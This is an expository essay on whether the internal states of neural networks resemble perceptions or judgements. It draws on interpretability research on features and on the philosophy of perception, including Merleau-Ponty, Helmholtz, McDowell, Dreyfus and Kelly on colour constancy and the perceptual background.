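# Embodiment and the nature of learned representations in neural networks

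## What it means for a representation to be like a judgement or like a perception

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Such networks sort photographs, steer robots and, as large language models, write text. While a network processes an input, its internal states carry information about words, images or things in the world. Researchers can read some of these states but disagree about what kind of states they are. Someone who looks at a table and someone who hears about it over the telephone both get information about it, but the first person sees the table, while the second only judges something to be true. Philosophers have long argued about how deep this difference goes and whether anything without a body could see in this sense. Most neural networks have no body, so the argument now extends to them.

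### Activations, features and representations

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum (a common rule turns negative sums into zero). It then passes the result to the units of the next layer. A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel brightnesses, and a text enters as a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units can be pictured as a single point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, called the activation space, and this point moves when the input changes.

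A network gets its weights through training, which usually starts from random values. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the output falls from the desired one (the right label for a photograph, say, or the next word of a text), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from input to input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Finding out what a network has learned therefore takes a separate investigation. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published an early one in 2014. They found that the early layers of AlexNet, an image network, detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers found single units in text networks that tracked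 quotation marks, brackets or negation, though nobody had trained the networks to pick these out.

Researchers call such things features, and the word has several uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a feature may be a single unit, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary of such directions, or a node in a circuit of connected parts. Single units lost favour because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The version with directions has a simple mathematical form, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes. If *a*(*x*) is a layer's activation for the input *x*, then

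*a*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)·φ₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·φ₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)·φₙ

Each φ is a fixed direction for one feature, and each *f*(*x*) is a number measuring how strongly the feature's pattern is present in *x*. The claim that activations add up in this way is a hypothesis.

The word "feature" can mean something inside a network or something in its input, such as a photograph. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the insides of networks, quotes two founding papers of the field in which the word switches between these senses. Philosophers distinguish them as vehicle and content. Suppose that an image network's activations move along a particular direction whenever a photograph contains a dog's snout, and that the network relies on this to output "dog". The movement along that direction is the vehicle, the state that does the representing, and it may span 300 units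 two-thirds of the way through the network. Its content is the snout in the photograph. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distinction separates research into what networks represent from research into which of their parts do the representing.

In the loosest usage, which is common in machine learning, every internal state that depends on the input represents the input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage also leaves no room for a representation to be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for a cup on their right, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. To call those states mistaken, one has to look at what the rest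 of the system does with them. Since judgements and perceptions can both be wrong, comparing them with network states requires a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.

### A white sheet half in shadow

When the shadow of a book falls across half of a white sheet of paper, the shaded half sends much less light to the eye, yet it does not look like grey paper. Vision scientists call this colour constancy. In *What do we see (when we do)?*, the philosopher Kelly gives the standard example that chalk looks white in shadow and coal looks black in sunlight, even when the coal sends more light to the eye. Kelly adds that a white wall seems different as the light changes, though one sees it as white throughout.

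A person at the desk can judge "the sheet is white all over", and she can also see the sheet as white under uneven light. How the judgement and the perception relate is controversial. Bertrand Russell thought that we only *believe* a table to be the same colour all over, while its parts look different. *Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* divides later theories into those on which the appearance itself stays constant and those on which it varies. In the second group, something close to a judgement usually supplies the stable colour. Maurice Merleau-Ponty rejected the idea that judgement supplies it. The definitions below rely only on the difference between the sentence she judges true and the way the sheet looks to her.

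A judgement also differs slightly from a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves "belief" for something a person has even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and "judgement" for a thought that is active at the time. Chalmers suggests that in a network, beliefs would correspond to weights and judgements to activations. Seeing also happens at a particular time, so it is better compared with judgement than with belief.

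### Six marks

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, describes a judgement as an active propositional state that affirms something and can serve as a premise or conclusion in reasoning. For example, the judgement that a sheet is white all over affirms a proposition, which is true or false and, on the usual view, consists of concepts. Together with the premise that the missing sheet was blue, it implies that this is not the missing sheet. Judgements can also involve "not", "or" and "if". One can judge that the sheet is not blue, but on Block's view one cannot see it as simply not blue; one sees it as white and infers that it is not blue. Seeing can still be accurate or inaccurate, much as the phrase "that white sheet" can fit its object or fail to fit it without being true or false. Many philosophers disagree and hold that any state with accuracy conditions is already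 propositional. Block replies that a state's role in reasoning determines whether it is propositional. Since even a thermometer reading can be accurate or inaccurate, Block's criterion is more useful for networks, where researchers can check how later computations use a state.

Judging that the sheet is white also requires a concept of white, though seeing it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains the central idea that a state can represent the world in a certain way even though whoever is in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. At the soft edge of the shadow, the brightness falls off through many slightly different shades. The woman at the desk can tell neighbouring shades apart but has a concept for hardly any of them. Gareth Evans raised this point about colours in 1982. John McDowell answered that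 she does have the concepts, since she can think "that shade" of each one. His critics reply that having a concept requires being able to recognise the thing again, and people can tell apart shades that they could not recognise a moment later. Kelly makes a further objection about a partly sunlit wall, which applies equally to the sheet. "That colour", thought first of the lit half and then of the shaded half, picks out the same white twice and so misses the difference in how the halves look. Christopher Peacocke thinks a concept of the illumination could capture the difference.

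McDowell's deeper reason for holding that perceptual content is conceptual is that perceptions could not otherwise justify beliefs, and no answer to that worry has been generally accepted. Networks raise a different difficulty. Theories of vision describe early stages of processing that register "zero-crossings", roughly the places where brightness changes most steeply, and a person can see without having that concept. Most of what goes on inside a network may be nonconceptual in the same way, so a state's lack of concepts is weak evidence that it resembles seeing. Block's account of a concept, as an element used in reasoning, problem-solving and decision, with no language required, at least gives researchers something to look for when asking whether a state resembles a judgement.

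The third mark is gradation. For Fred Dretske, a representation carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing further about the object, and in analog form if it always carries more. The sentence "the sheet is white" leaves out everything else about the sheet, while a view of the sheet also shows its size, its tilt and the line of the shadow. A related idea is iconic format, in which parts or degrees of the vehicle correspond to parts or degrees of what it represents. Pictures are iconic, and so are thermometers, in which a larger change in temperature moves the mercury further. Every activation in a network is a number, so gradation by itself proves little unless we know what the number measures. Judgements also have degrees. Chalmers describes credence, or degree of belief, as when someone gives rain today a probability of one in four. Being 70 per cent sure that the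 sheet is white is a graded judgement, whereas seeing the shaded half as somewhat dimmer is a matter of how dim the paper looks.

If the lamp in a windowless room is switched off, a person inside stops seeing the room but can go on making judgements about it. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, uses this difference to distinguish perception from thought in general. Perception needs continued stimulation of the senses, whereas a judgement needs it at most to get started. Applying this distinction to a network takes some care, because in a sense all activations depend on the input. The informative cases are those in which a state that represents some detail occurs after that detail has passed in the input, or when it never appeared there.

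She also sees the sheet from a particular position. Kelly's example is two 60-foot trees, one 100 yards away and the other 200. They look like big trees of the same size, but if you close one eye and hold up your thumb, the nearer tree matches the whole thumb and the farther one matches the thumbnail. Distance, orientation and lighting all affect how a thing looks. The judgement "The sheet is white all over" includes no such perspective, so she could email it to someone in another country, who would then judge exactly the same thing.

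Finally, to judge is to hold something true. Chalmers separates a proposition from the attitude someone takes to it, since one can believe, want or merely suppose that the house is empty. Perception presents a scene, which the perceiver may decline to believe. In the waterfall illusion, a stationary object seen after a long look at moving water seems both to move and to stay where it is, but people who experience this do not believe a contradiction. This difference is less secure than the others, though, because Chalmers is willing to say that a bee sensing its surroundings endorses a map-like structure that can be true or false. In this broad sense of endorsement, perception also involves an attitude.

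| Mark | Judgement-like | Perception-like | What to look for in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional form | True or false; takes "not" and "or"; works as a premise | Fits the scene well or badly | Whether later steps combine the state with others as an inference would |
| Concepts | Requires the concepts that specify its content | Does not require them | Whether the same component does its work across many different thoughts or tasks |
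| Gradation | Discrete, or graded in confidence | Graded in step with the thing it represents; often iconic | What quantity the activation follows |
| Tie to the input | Outlasts the input | Lasts as long as the input does | Whether the state occurs when the relevant detail is absent |
| Viewpoint | The same from anywhere | Includes position, distance, lighting | Whether the state shifts with the circumstances while the fact stays fixed |
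| Stance | Held true | Presented | Whether the network's answers rely on the state as correct or can set it aside |

### When the marks come apart

All six marks agree in the case of the sheet of paper, so it is useful for definitions but a poor guide to harder cases. Beck describes a hummingbird that often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. If it returns to a flower too early, the flower is empty, and if it returns too late, a competitor has been there. To time the visit, the bird has to combine the rate at which the flower refills with the time since it was last drained. Beck argues that it can do this with graded magnitudes alone, without propositions, while the flower is out of sight. So the bird's state is graded and nonconceptual like a perception, but as detached from present stimulation as a judgement. Mental images are similar, since one can shut one's eyes and picture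 a sofa going through a doorway. A road map mixes formats, with distances drawn to scale and towns labelled in words. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) goes further and maintains that much of human thought depends on iconic representations. Block accepts that thought uses perceptual materials in imagery and mental maps.

For networks, this means that a state can have one mark of perception without the others. A researcher who finds that a state is smoothly graded still has to find out whether it is also tied to the input or has a viewpoint. Some states will have marks of both perception and judgement, and others may not count as either. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature on Chalmers's view, but hardly anyone would say that it sees or judges that the room is cold.

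The answer may also differ between layers of a single network. A layer's depth is a poor substitute for the marks that distinguish perception from judgement. Block counts seeing a face as a face as perception, even though faces come late in visual processing, and a deep layer could hold representations that are just as perception-like.

### Format, content and experience

Discussions of representation often confuse a state's format, its content, and the kind of state it is, such as a perception or a judgement. Format is the structure of the vehicle, and content is what the state represents. A mercury column and a printed numeral can both represent 60 degrees in different formats, and a column of the same shape could just as well represent air pressure. Richard Heck has argued that a perception and a belief could in principle share a content, and that only the belief would require its owner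 to have the relevant concepts; Block takes a similar view. José Luis Bermúdez objects that this leaves unexplained why only the belief needs concepts, and that a difference in content is the natural explanation. Either way, knowing what a network state represents does not settle which kind of state it is.

The format and content of a system's representations do not settle whether it experiences anything. The early stages of human vision register edges without the person's awareness, and Block allows that unconscious processing can represent any property that conscious perception attributes to things. A network could therefore have a state with every perception-like feature in the table and experience nothing. Chalmers avoids the parallel dispute over whether AI systems have minds by writing about "generalized" attitudes, which a system might have without a mind. The evidence from networks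 in the following sections concerns format and content, so it leaves the question of experience open.

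## Why phenomenologists deny that seeing is judging

Some of the oldest evidence about how seeing differs from judging comes from people's descriptions of what they see. Phenomenology is the philosophical movement that turned such description into a method. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty used this method to argue against the idea that seeing something means judging that it is there. If he was right, a system could have many judgement-like states without having anything like sight.

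### Description as a source of evidence

A phenomenologist starts by describing how things look, setting aside what she knows about light, eyes and nerves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, she must also avoid reconstructing the experience from mental acts that she assumes must have produced it. This is hard because knowing the causes can influence the description. Merleau-Ponty's example is the moon, which looks enormous near the horizon but, through a cardboard tube, looks no bigger there than it does overhead. Some theorists concluded that it never really looks bigger, either because the image on the retina is the same size in both positions or because a careful look reveals the true size. Merleau-Ponty objects that these theorists report what people ought to see rather than what they do see. The tube hides the landscape, which is part of the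 reason the moon looks so big.

Merleau-Ponty's own impressions would have been weak evidence alone, so he relied on the work of others, especially the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see organised wholes rather than sums of separate points. He also used clinical cases, above all that of Schneider, a brain-injured patient whom Adhémar Gelb and Kurt Goldstein had examined. Illusions are particularly useful because they separate the object, the way it looks and the viewer's opinion of it. In ordinary vision all three agree, so nobody can tell which of them depends on which.

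### The view under attack

Merleau-Ponty's target is a view he calls intellectualism, which holds that the senses deliver meagre data, roughly one item for each point of stimulation, and the mind judges what must have caused them. The classic source is Descartes's *Second Meditation* (1641; English translation 1984), in which he holds a piece of fresh wax near a fire. The wax loses its taste and smell, changes colour and shape, and melts, yet it is still the same wax. Descartes concludes that he grasps the wax through the mind alone, not through the senses, and not through imagination either, since wax can take on more shapes than he could ever picture.

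Descartes notices that everyday speech conflicts with this conclusion, because we say that we see the wax, not that we judge it to be there. He compares this with looking out of the window at men crossing the square. He would normally say that he sees the men, but he sees only hats and coats, which could conceal automata. "I judge that they are men", he writes, and he thinks he judges the wax to be there in the same way.

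Two centuries later, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz built a scientific theory on similar lines. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), he argues that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as the same object under the same conditions always produces the same sign. Helmholtz thought that people learn what the signs mean through what he called unconscious inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you put the two fingers together with a grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but now you suppose that there is only one. The number of grains you suppose there are therefore depends on the position of your fingers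 as well as on the sensations.

Helmholtz extended the idea to the belief that things exist while nobody is looking at them. A person who can bring back a sensation at will, by turning his eyes or moving his hand, concludes that he could have had it at any moment in between. Helmholtz called this a kind of inductive inference and thought it gave people their idea of lasting objects side by side in space.

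### Merleau-Ponty's argument

The chapter on attention and judgement is dense, and Merleau-Ponty often presents his opponents' views as if they were his own before he answers them. Its main argument is roughly as follows.

1. The intellectualist takes a sensation to be whatever a stimulus produces in the body, point by point.
2. What people see nearly always goes beyond this. Two eyes receive two images, for instance, and we see one object. The intellectualist credits the surplus to judgement, and since even a glance has some surplus, all seeing turns out to be judging.
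3. In that case nothing separates seeing something from believing that one sees it. But we need this distinction to describe a person who hallucinates.
4. The intellectualist can reply that a sane person judges from sufficient signs and a hallucinating person does not. Then the two judgements have the same form, and the difference lies in what each person has to go on. The sane person must have taken in something meaningful before judging.
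5. Judgement cannot have supplied that meaning by inference, because an inference needs premises. The textbook signs of distance include the angle between the eyes, the focus of the lenses and the mismatch between the two retinal images. Someone looking at a tree is aware of none of them.
6. Judgement therefore presupposes a scene that already has a sense, and it only puts into words what the perceiver has found there.

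The steps about hallucination are less secure than they look. A critic can say that a real oasis affects the eyes of the person who sees it, but not the eyes of the person who hallucinates it. That difference would distinguish seeing from believing that one sees, without any special layer of meaning.

Merleau-Ponty has better evidence in cases where what a person sees differs from what they judge at the same time. A line drawing of a cube can look as though we see it from above or from below. Someone who knows this and wants the drawing to switch may still have to wait. A large cardboard box looks heavier than a small one of the same cardboard, and Merleau-Ponty says that he senses the extra weight in his hand before anything has pressed on it. The intellectualist must therefore say that he merely judges the box to be heavier, which Merleau-Ponty thinks gets the experience wrong. For him,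 to judge is to take a position that is meant to hold for oneself at other times and for other people, while to sense something is to go along with how it appears, without asking whether it is true.

Zöllner's illusion illustrates the whole argument. Short slanting strokes cross several long parallel lines, the slant reverses from one line to the next, and neighbouring lines seem to converge. Suppose an experimenter asks a woman to compare the long lines and ignore the strokes, and she says the lines converge. On the intellectualist account, she has failed to follow the instruction because she compared each line together with its strokes.

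Merleau-Ponty asks why the instruction is so hard to follow. If she had an impression of parallel lines and then misjudged it, correcting the judgement should let her see the lines as parallel. But even after she measures the gap with a ruler and finds it constant, they still look as though they converge. Nobody has ever experienced the supposed impression of parallel lines. The theorist assumes it exists because the lines are parallel on paper. The strokes have already changed the lines in the figure she sees, so if she judges falsely, she is reporting that figure. Merleau-Ponty adds that the slant disappears when one looks hard at the lines themselves and returns when one looks away. If so, looking differently can change how the lines appear, even though changing one's opinion cannot.

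Merleau-Ponty calls the strokes motives rather than premises, and by a motive he means something between a cause and a reason. A church tower looks farther away when the hills and fields in front of it are visible than when a screen hides them. Nobody infers the distance from the fields, but the fields are not a wholly unnoticed cause either, because people see them at the edge of their attention, and seeing them is part of seeing the tower as far off.

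Merleau-Ponty treats a clinical case in the same way. A patient whose eye muscles are paralysed tries to look left, and the whole scene seems to slide to the left. Older psychologists thought the patient deduced that the landscape had moved from the premises that his eyes had turned and his retinal image had not moved. But the patient knows nothing about his retinal image. He only has the intention to look left, and Merleau-Ponty holds that this intention directly makes the scene appear to move.

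The idea of a motive works well for the fields and the intention, which the person has some awareness of. It is much less convincing for the mismatch between retinal images. Merleau-Ponty says that perception knows this mismatch tacitly, "under veiled forms", but it is hard to see how that differs from saying that the visual system uses the mismatch without the person's knowledge, which Helmholtz could have accepted.

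### Inference that nobody notices

Helmholtz knew that illusions persist even when we know they are false. He pointed out that the sun still seems to sink behind a stationary horizon every evening, even to people who know that the earth is turning. He took this to show only that the inferences are involuntary. The persistence of an illusion is therefore evidence against the claim that we see whatever we believe, but not against unconscious inference.

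In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in more detail how an inference could be immune to belief. *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (Müller, 2005) describes his proposal that vision depends on modules, which are specialised mechanisms that work fast and automatically. A module can use sensory input and its own stored information, but not the person's other beliefs. In Zöllner's figure, a module could compute the direction of each long line by rules that usually work but go wrong here because of the strokes. It would have no access to what the woman learned from her ruler. She would see the lines as converging while knowing that they were parallel, and she would be unaware of any reasoning.

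This is a good answer to the claim in step 5 that a person must be aware of the premises of an inference. Merleau-Ponty says that the signs of distance are missing "if we hold ourselves to the phenomena", but a defender of modules has no reason to limit herself to what people experience. A mechanism can use the angle between the eyes even if nobody notices it.

This weakens the intellectualist's position considerably, though, because the woman does not affirm what the module produces, cannot revise it in the light of evidence and need not use it in her reasoning. It is not her judgement by Merleau-Ponty's definition or by Block's. Hamlyn criticises Helmholtz for dividing sensation from intellectual processes too simply. With only those two categories, everything that goes beyond the stimulus has to count as intellectual, but a reflex-like computation does not fit either category very well.

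How closely a module's work resembles judgement depends on its output. Fodor thought that the visual module sorts things into everyday categories such as "dog". Hilary Putnam took this to mean that it produces statements like "That is a dog", in which case its output would be propositional even if the person declined to believe it. Müller doubts that a sealed, innate mechanism could have the concept of a dog at all. He proposes that the sealed stage has nonconceptual content and that concepts enter at a later stage, which he calls experience. Modularity is the strongest reply to Merleau-Ponty, but Müller's version of it is close to Merleau-Ponty's own view on whether early vision is conceptual. Müller also points out that the evidence for modules was thin at the time. Fodor had already cited the persistence of illusions when he admitted that his arguments so far were only impressionistic.

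Predictive accounts of the brain have since brought Helmholtz back into favour. They hold that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory input and corrects the guess when the input does not fit. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls Helmholtz's inferences "smart bets" and praises the idea as a beautiful explanation of illusions. In a familiar example, a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, because light usually comes from above. If you turn the page upside down, the disc looks like a dent.

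Merleau-Ponty also observes that an upside-down landscape is hard to recognise, and that a square standing on one corner hardly looks like a square, although the intellect knows that neither has changed. He takes this as proof that perception is not an act of the understanding. But a visual system that relies on the assumption that light comes from above will also be sensitive to the orientation of objects. The observation therefore counts against a detached intellect of the kind Descartes describes, but predictive accounts can explain it.

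Carman and Hansen (2006) remark in *Sensation, Judgment, and the Phenomenal Field* that theories of perception since 1945 have continued to take empiricist and intellectualist models for granted. A phenomenologist could say this of predictive accounts too, and could rightly add that nobody who sees a bump has placed a bet. But in those accounts, "bet" describes what nerve cells compute, which the perceiver need not notice.

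The two sides are closer than the polemics suggest. In the same chapter Merleau-Ponty considers a more generous reading of Descartes, on which perception is a judgement made without awareness of its reasons, and he finds a good deal of truth in it. But Helmholtz thinks the reasons exist before the perception and go unnoticed, whereas Merleau-Ponty says that perception creates the data and their meaning together. Merleau-Ponty's claim is plausible as a description of what people experience, but it cannot be right about the eye, because light from the strokes reaches the retina before anyone sees a slant.

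### Concepts without acts of judging

John McDowell accepts that seeing is not judging but denies that seeing is therefore nonconceptual. In his view, a person who has learned the relevant concepts uses them passively when she sees that the lines converge. She makes a judgement only when she then endorses what she sees or refuses to.

Gareth Evans had used the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue the opposite. In this illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal even when you have no doubt that they are equal. Evans concluded that the experience is not a judgement and so is not conceptual. The philosopher Alva Noë objects that the last step works only if concepts come into play solely through judgement. He also thinks the illusion suggests that experience is conceptual. The way the lines look conflicts with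 what you know about them, and two states can conflict only if they have the same kind of content. So if the knowledge is conceptual, the experience must be too.

That second argument is not decisive. A photograph can conflict with a written description of the same room, and a thermometer reading can conflict with a weather forecast, even though the formats differ. Two states must concern the same lengths to conflict, but it is not obvious that both must consist of concepts.

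Noë makes a similar complaint about Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who did most to apply Merleau-Ponty's ideas to skill. In a long exchange with McDowell, Dreyfus argued that beginners are guided by concepts and rules, and that experts stop needing them. His favourite example was lightning chess, in which a master moves too fast to analyse the position. The master can give a reason for the move afterwards, but Dreyfus thinks this doesn't prove that the reason guided the move, just as finding the refrigerator light on when you open the door doesn't prove that it stays on when the door is shut.

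Noë thinks Dreyfus shares the intellectualist's main assumption, that understanding operates only when someone explicitly deliberates. A baseball player follows the rules without thinking about them, but they still influence how he acts, because he knows them, cares about getting them right and can argue about them with an umpire. Dreyfus might reply that a chess master often cannot state any general rule and can only point at the board and say that the position requires this move. Noë answers that this is already a good reason, just as "Stand over there!" is a precise enough order even if nobody could specify the spot to the millimetre. People can also become expert at using rules, so rule-following cannot distinguish masters from beginners. And experts routinely get confused, make mistakes and stop to think while playing, which would be odd if thought had no place in expert play.

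Noë is right that a lack of deliberation does not show a lack of concepts, and this weakens Dreyfus's case considerably. But Noë also says that the rules influence the player normatively, not causally, by settling what counts as playing correctly. His examples therefore leave open what goes on in the player, which was the point of the refrigerator comparison.

This objection applies less easily to Merleau-Ponty, because he allows that past learning fills everyday perception. When he looks quickly round his room to get his bearings, he picks out the door, the window and the table, and hardly sees more of them than their meaning. When he stops to contemplate a tree, its particular arrangement of branches and light has to take shape before him, even though he already knows what a tree is. McDowell can say that both cases involve concepts. He and Merleau-Ponty agree that neither requires a judgement,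 and the evidence for this is good. But the illusions do not show whether someone without the concepts could see the room or the tree in the same way.

### What description can show about a mechanism

Helmholtz's long dispute with the physiologist Ewald Hering shows that describing how things look may reveal little about why they look that way. When a person's eyes are fixed on one point, certain other points seem to lie on a straight line with it, all at the same distance, although they lie on a curve. Helmholtz thought that the brain learns to reconcile the two retinal images through unconscious inference. Hering thought that the ability is inborn and works as automatically as a heartbeat. They agreed on how the points look, so closer attention to their appearance would not have told them who was right.

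A description of perceptual experience tells the theorist what needs explaining. An account of Zöllner's illusion has to explain why the lines still seem to converge after the viewer has checked with a ruler that they are parallel, and an account of distance has to explain why a tower looks closer when a screen hides the fields in front of it. Any theory on which the viewer consciously works out what she sees, or sees whatever she believes, fails to explain these cases. A theory of unnoticed computation may explain them, and theorists then have to choose between it and its rivals on the basis of experiments and what the nervous system does.

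Merleau-Ponty would not have minded all of this. He says that a philosopher of perception tries to understand it from the inside and no longer tries to explain it. Gardner notes, however, that the book's heavy use of psychological research encourages readers to treat it as psychology, as do Merleau-Ponty's attacks on Helmholtz-style explanations.

The word "representation" is also ambiguous. *Representation and deliberate action* distinguishes representations that a person is conscious of from those that consist of brain activity. Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus both reject, on phenomenological grounds, the idea that people are aware only of inner pictures that stand between them and the world. A woman looking at a table experiences a table in front of her, not a picture of one. Dreyfus also denies that there are any representations in the brain, but she cannot tell from her experience whether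 he is right, because it would be the same either way.

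## How body and background shape what is seen

Merleau-Ponty holds that a half-shaded sheet of paper looks white to a person because of things she pays no attention to, not because she judges it to be white. These things are the light in the room, the objects around the sheet and her own readiness to move. Philosophers call such things the background, but they disagree about what belongs to it.

### Three versions of the background

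Martin Heidegger's version, in *Being and Time* (1927), is about useful things. A carpenter making a shelf attends to the shelf and hardly notices her hammer. She understands the hammer by using it, and using it well takes familiarity with nails, boards, workbenches and what people want shelves for. Heidegger calls things that people use in this way ready-to-hand. People usually start to notice them when something goes wrong. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, describe a woman who reaches for her coffee while reading and ignores the cup until she spills it. She then gives the cup her full attention, and may start to think about how careless she was or who gave it to her.

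Heidegger calls the seeing that guides such activity *Umsicht*, or circumspection. Kelly (2005), in *Perceptual Normativity and Human Freedom*, compares it to walking along a pavement, where people steer around one another without looking for obstacles as they would look for lost keys. Kelly adds that a doorway stops drawing someone through once she notices the pull. That seems too strong. Çavuş and Yoshimi point out that two people cooking together constantly ask each other for things and redirect each other's attention while they carry on with skilled work.

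In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle uses "the Background" to mean the capacities that are not themselves representations but without which representations would have no definite meaning. In one of his examples, "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet people know to use a mower on the grass and a knife on the cake. Further instructions could rule out mowing the cake, but each would also need interpreting. Searle concludes that understanding must eventually rest on knowing how to do things.

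What Merleau-Ponty calls the background includes a person's habits and posture as well as features of the scene. Someone looking at a bowl of fruit is vaguely aware of the sofa and the window behind it. The lighting plays a similar role, since she sees the fruit by it without looking at the light itself.

The capacities that make up Searle's Background never appear in experience, even at the edge of attention. He also thinks they belong to the individual mind, so a brain kept alive in a vat would have the same Background as an embodied person with the same thoughts and experiences. Heidegger could not accept this, because he sees familiarity with a workshop as a way of living among real tools and other people. Merleau-Ponty locates the background in the relation between a body and its surroundings. He thinks the body plays a part every time a person sees something, whereas on Searle's view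 it may matter only because it helped to train the brain.

### Why the shaded half looks white

The light a surface sends to the eye is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light, a grey card reflects 20 per cent, and a book's shadow cuts the light on half of the sheet to a quarter. If 100 units of light fall on the lit half, it sends 80 to the eye and the shaded half sends 20. The grey card, lying beside the sheet in full light, also sends 20, so the amount of light alone cannot distinguish shaded white from well-lit grey. Olkkonen and Ekroll describe the visual system's task as separating the light signal into a part due to the object and a part due to the illumination. This problem has no unique solution without further constraints, such as prior knowledge about surfaces and lights.

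The angle an object spans in the visual field also does not determine its size. A sheet of paper 30 centimetres long spans about 17 degrees from one metre away and about half that from two metres, which is the angle a sheet half as long would span from one metre. Yet the paper does not seem to shrink when the viewer moves back.

Ewald Hering proposed that when the light is visibly abnormal, people see an object in the colour they remember from the conditions in which they have most often seen it. Kelly objects that if an object were half in shadow, the shaded half would then look exactly like the lit half, and nobody could see the edge of the shadow.

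According to the theory of unconscious inference, the brain estimates an object's distance and multiplies it by the visual angle to get the size, or estimates the illumination to work out the colour. Kelly considers this an advance on Hering because it gives the surroundings a role, but he objects that it treats distance and light as if people saw them as measured quantities. On this theory, the only difference between seeing a man at 10 yards and at 100 yards is that he looks ten times as far away at 100. Kelly says the view from 100 yards is also worse, though the man looks the size of a man at both distances.

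Merleau-Ponty thinks that each object, like a painting in a gallery, has a best distance and angle from which to see it. He calls the distance to an object "a tension which fluctuates round a norm". Kelly takes this norm to mean the conditions in which one *ought* to see the thing, whereas Hering's normal conditions were simply the most frequent ones. Kelly compares perceiving to a conversation in which the other person stands too close and you back away without any prior idea of the right distance. The perceiver likewise doesn't compare her view with a standard she has in mind.

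Suppose the woman at the desk wants to read a faint pencil note on the shaded half of the sheet. She tilts the paper towards the lamp without thinking about the lamp. On Kelly's reading, she takes the shadow into account by feeling that her view is poorer there and that a certain movement would improve it. Merleau-Ponty says that the lighting leads her gaze to where she can see the colour best. The shaded half looks to her like white paper in poor light because she is already responding to how it would look in good light. If the sheet is across the room, she feels too far away to see it well. How near she needs to be depends partly on the sheet's size, so for Kelly this feeling is also an experience of its size. Doyon (2015), in *Perception and normative self-consciousness*, finds a similar pull towards a better view in the lectures of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology.

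This description fits someone who is trying to see something well, but people also see a sheet as white at a glance, with no wish to see it better. Kelly can reply that the pull is often too slight to notice, and he holds that perception in its basic form mostly goes unnoticed. But his case against unconscious inference rests on a description of experience, and an unnoticed tension is no easier to describe than an unnoticed inference.

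### Movement and style

Alva Noë doubts that seeing involves a best view. A close view of a coin is better for reading its date, but he holds that vision itself has no particular purpose and that every view of the coin is a way of seeing it. Kelly partly agrees, since he says that the view that best shows a jacket's texture doesn't show its shape properly. A defender of norms can reply that the best view depends on what the person is doing. Wall (2019) makes this argument about a red scarf. On her interpretation of Merleau-Ponty, the norm for seeing the scarf depends on both the wearer's interests and the scarf's colour and texture, and it cannot be reduced to either.

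Noë explains constancy by what he calls sensorimotor knowledge, a practical grasp of how things would look if they or the perceiver moved. A Frisbee looks elliptical from an angle, and people see it as round because they know how that look would change if they tilted it. Similarly, the woman at the desk sees the shaded half as white because she knows how it would brighten if she slid it out of the shadow. She needs to know how the views would differ, but she doesn't need to feel that one is better.

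Matherne argues in *Merleau-Ponty on Style as the Key to Perceptual Presence and Constancy* that both accounts leave out what holds an object's appearances together. She takes up Susanna Schellenberg's objection to Noë. Someone might know how white paper looks in every kind of light and still have no reason to treat the morning and evening appearances as belonging to one sheet.

To explain what unites a thing's appearances, Kelly (2004), in *Seeing Things in Merleau-Ponty*, builds on Merleau-Ponty's passage about a lamp whose back is the side that it "shows" to the fireplace. Kelly concludes that the real lamp is the lamp as seen from everywhere at once. Nobody can have that view, but it serves as a norm from which every actual view deviates. Matherne doubts that this is Merleau-Ponty's position and argues that he describes the view from everywhere to criticise it. A few lines later he objects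 that a human gaze never takes in more than one side, and elsewhere he says that a thing must have hidden sides to be a thing. She adds that it is strange to identify the real lamp on the table with an unreachable ideal. However, she sides with Kelly against Noë. She thinks that some views are better than others because they do more to fulfil what the perceiver's body is set to do.

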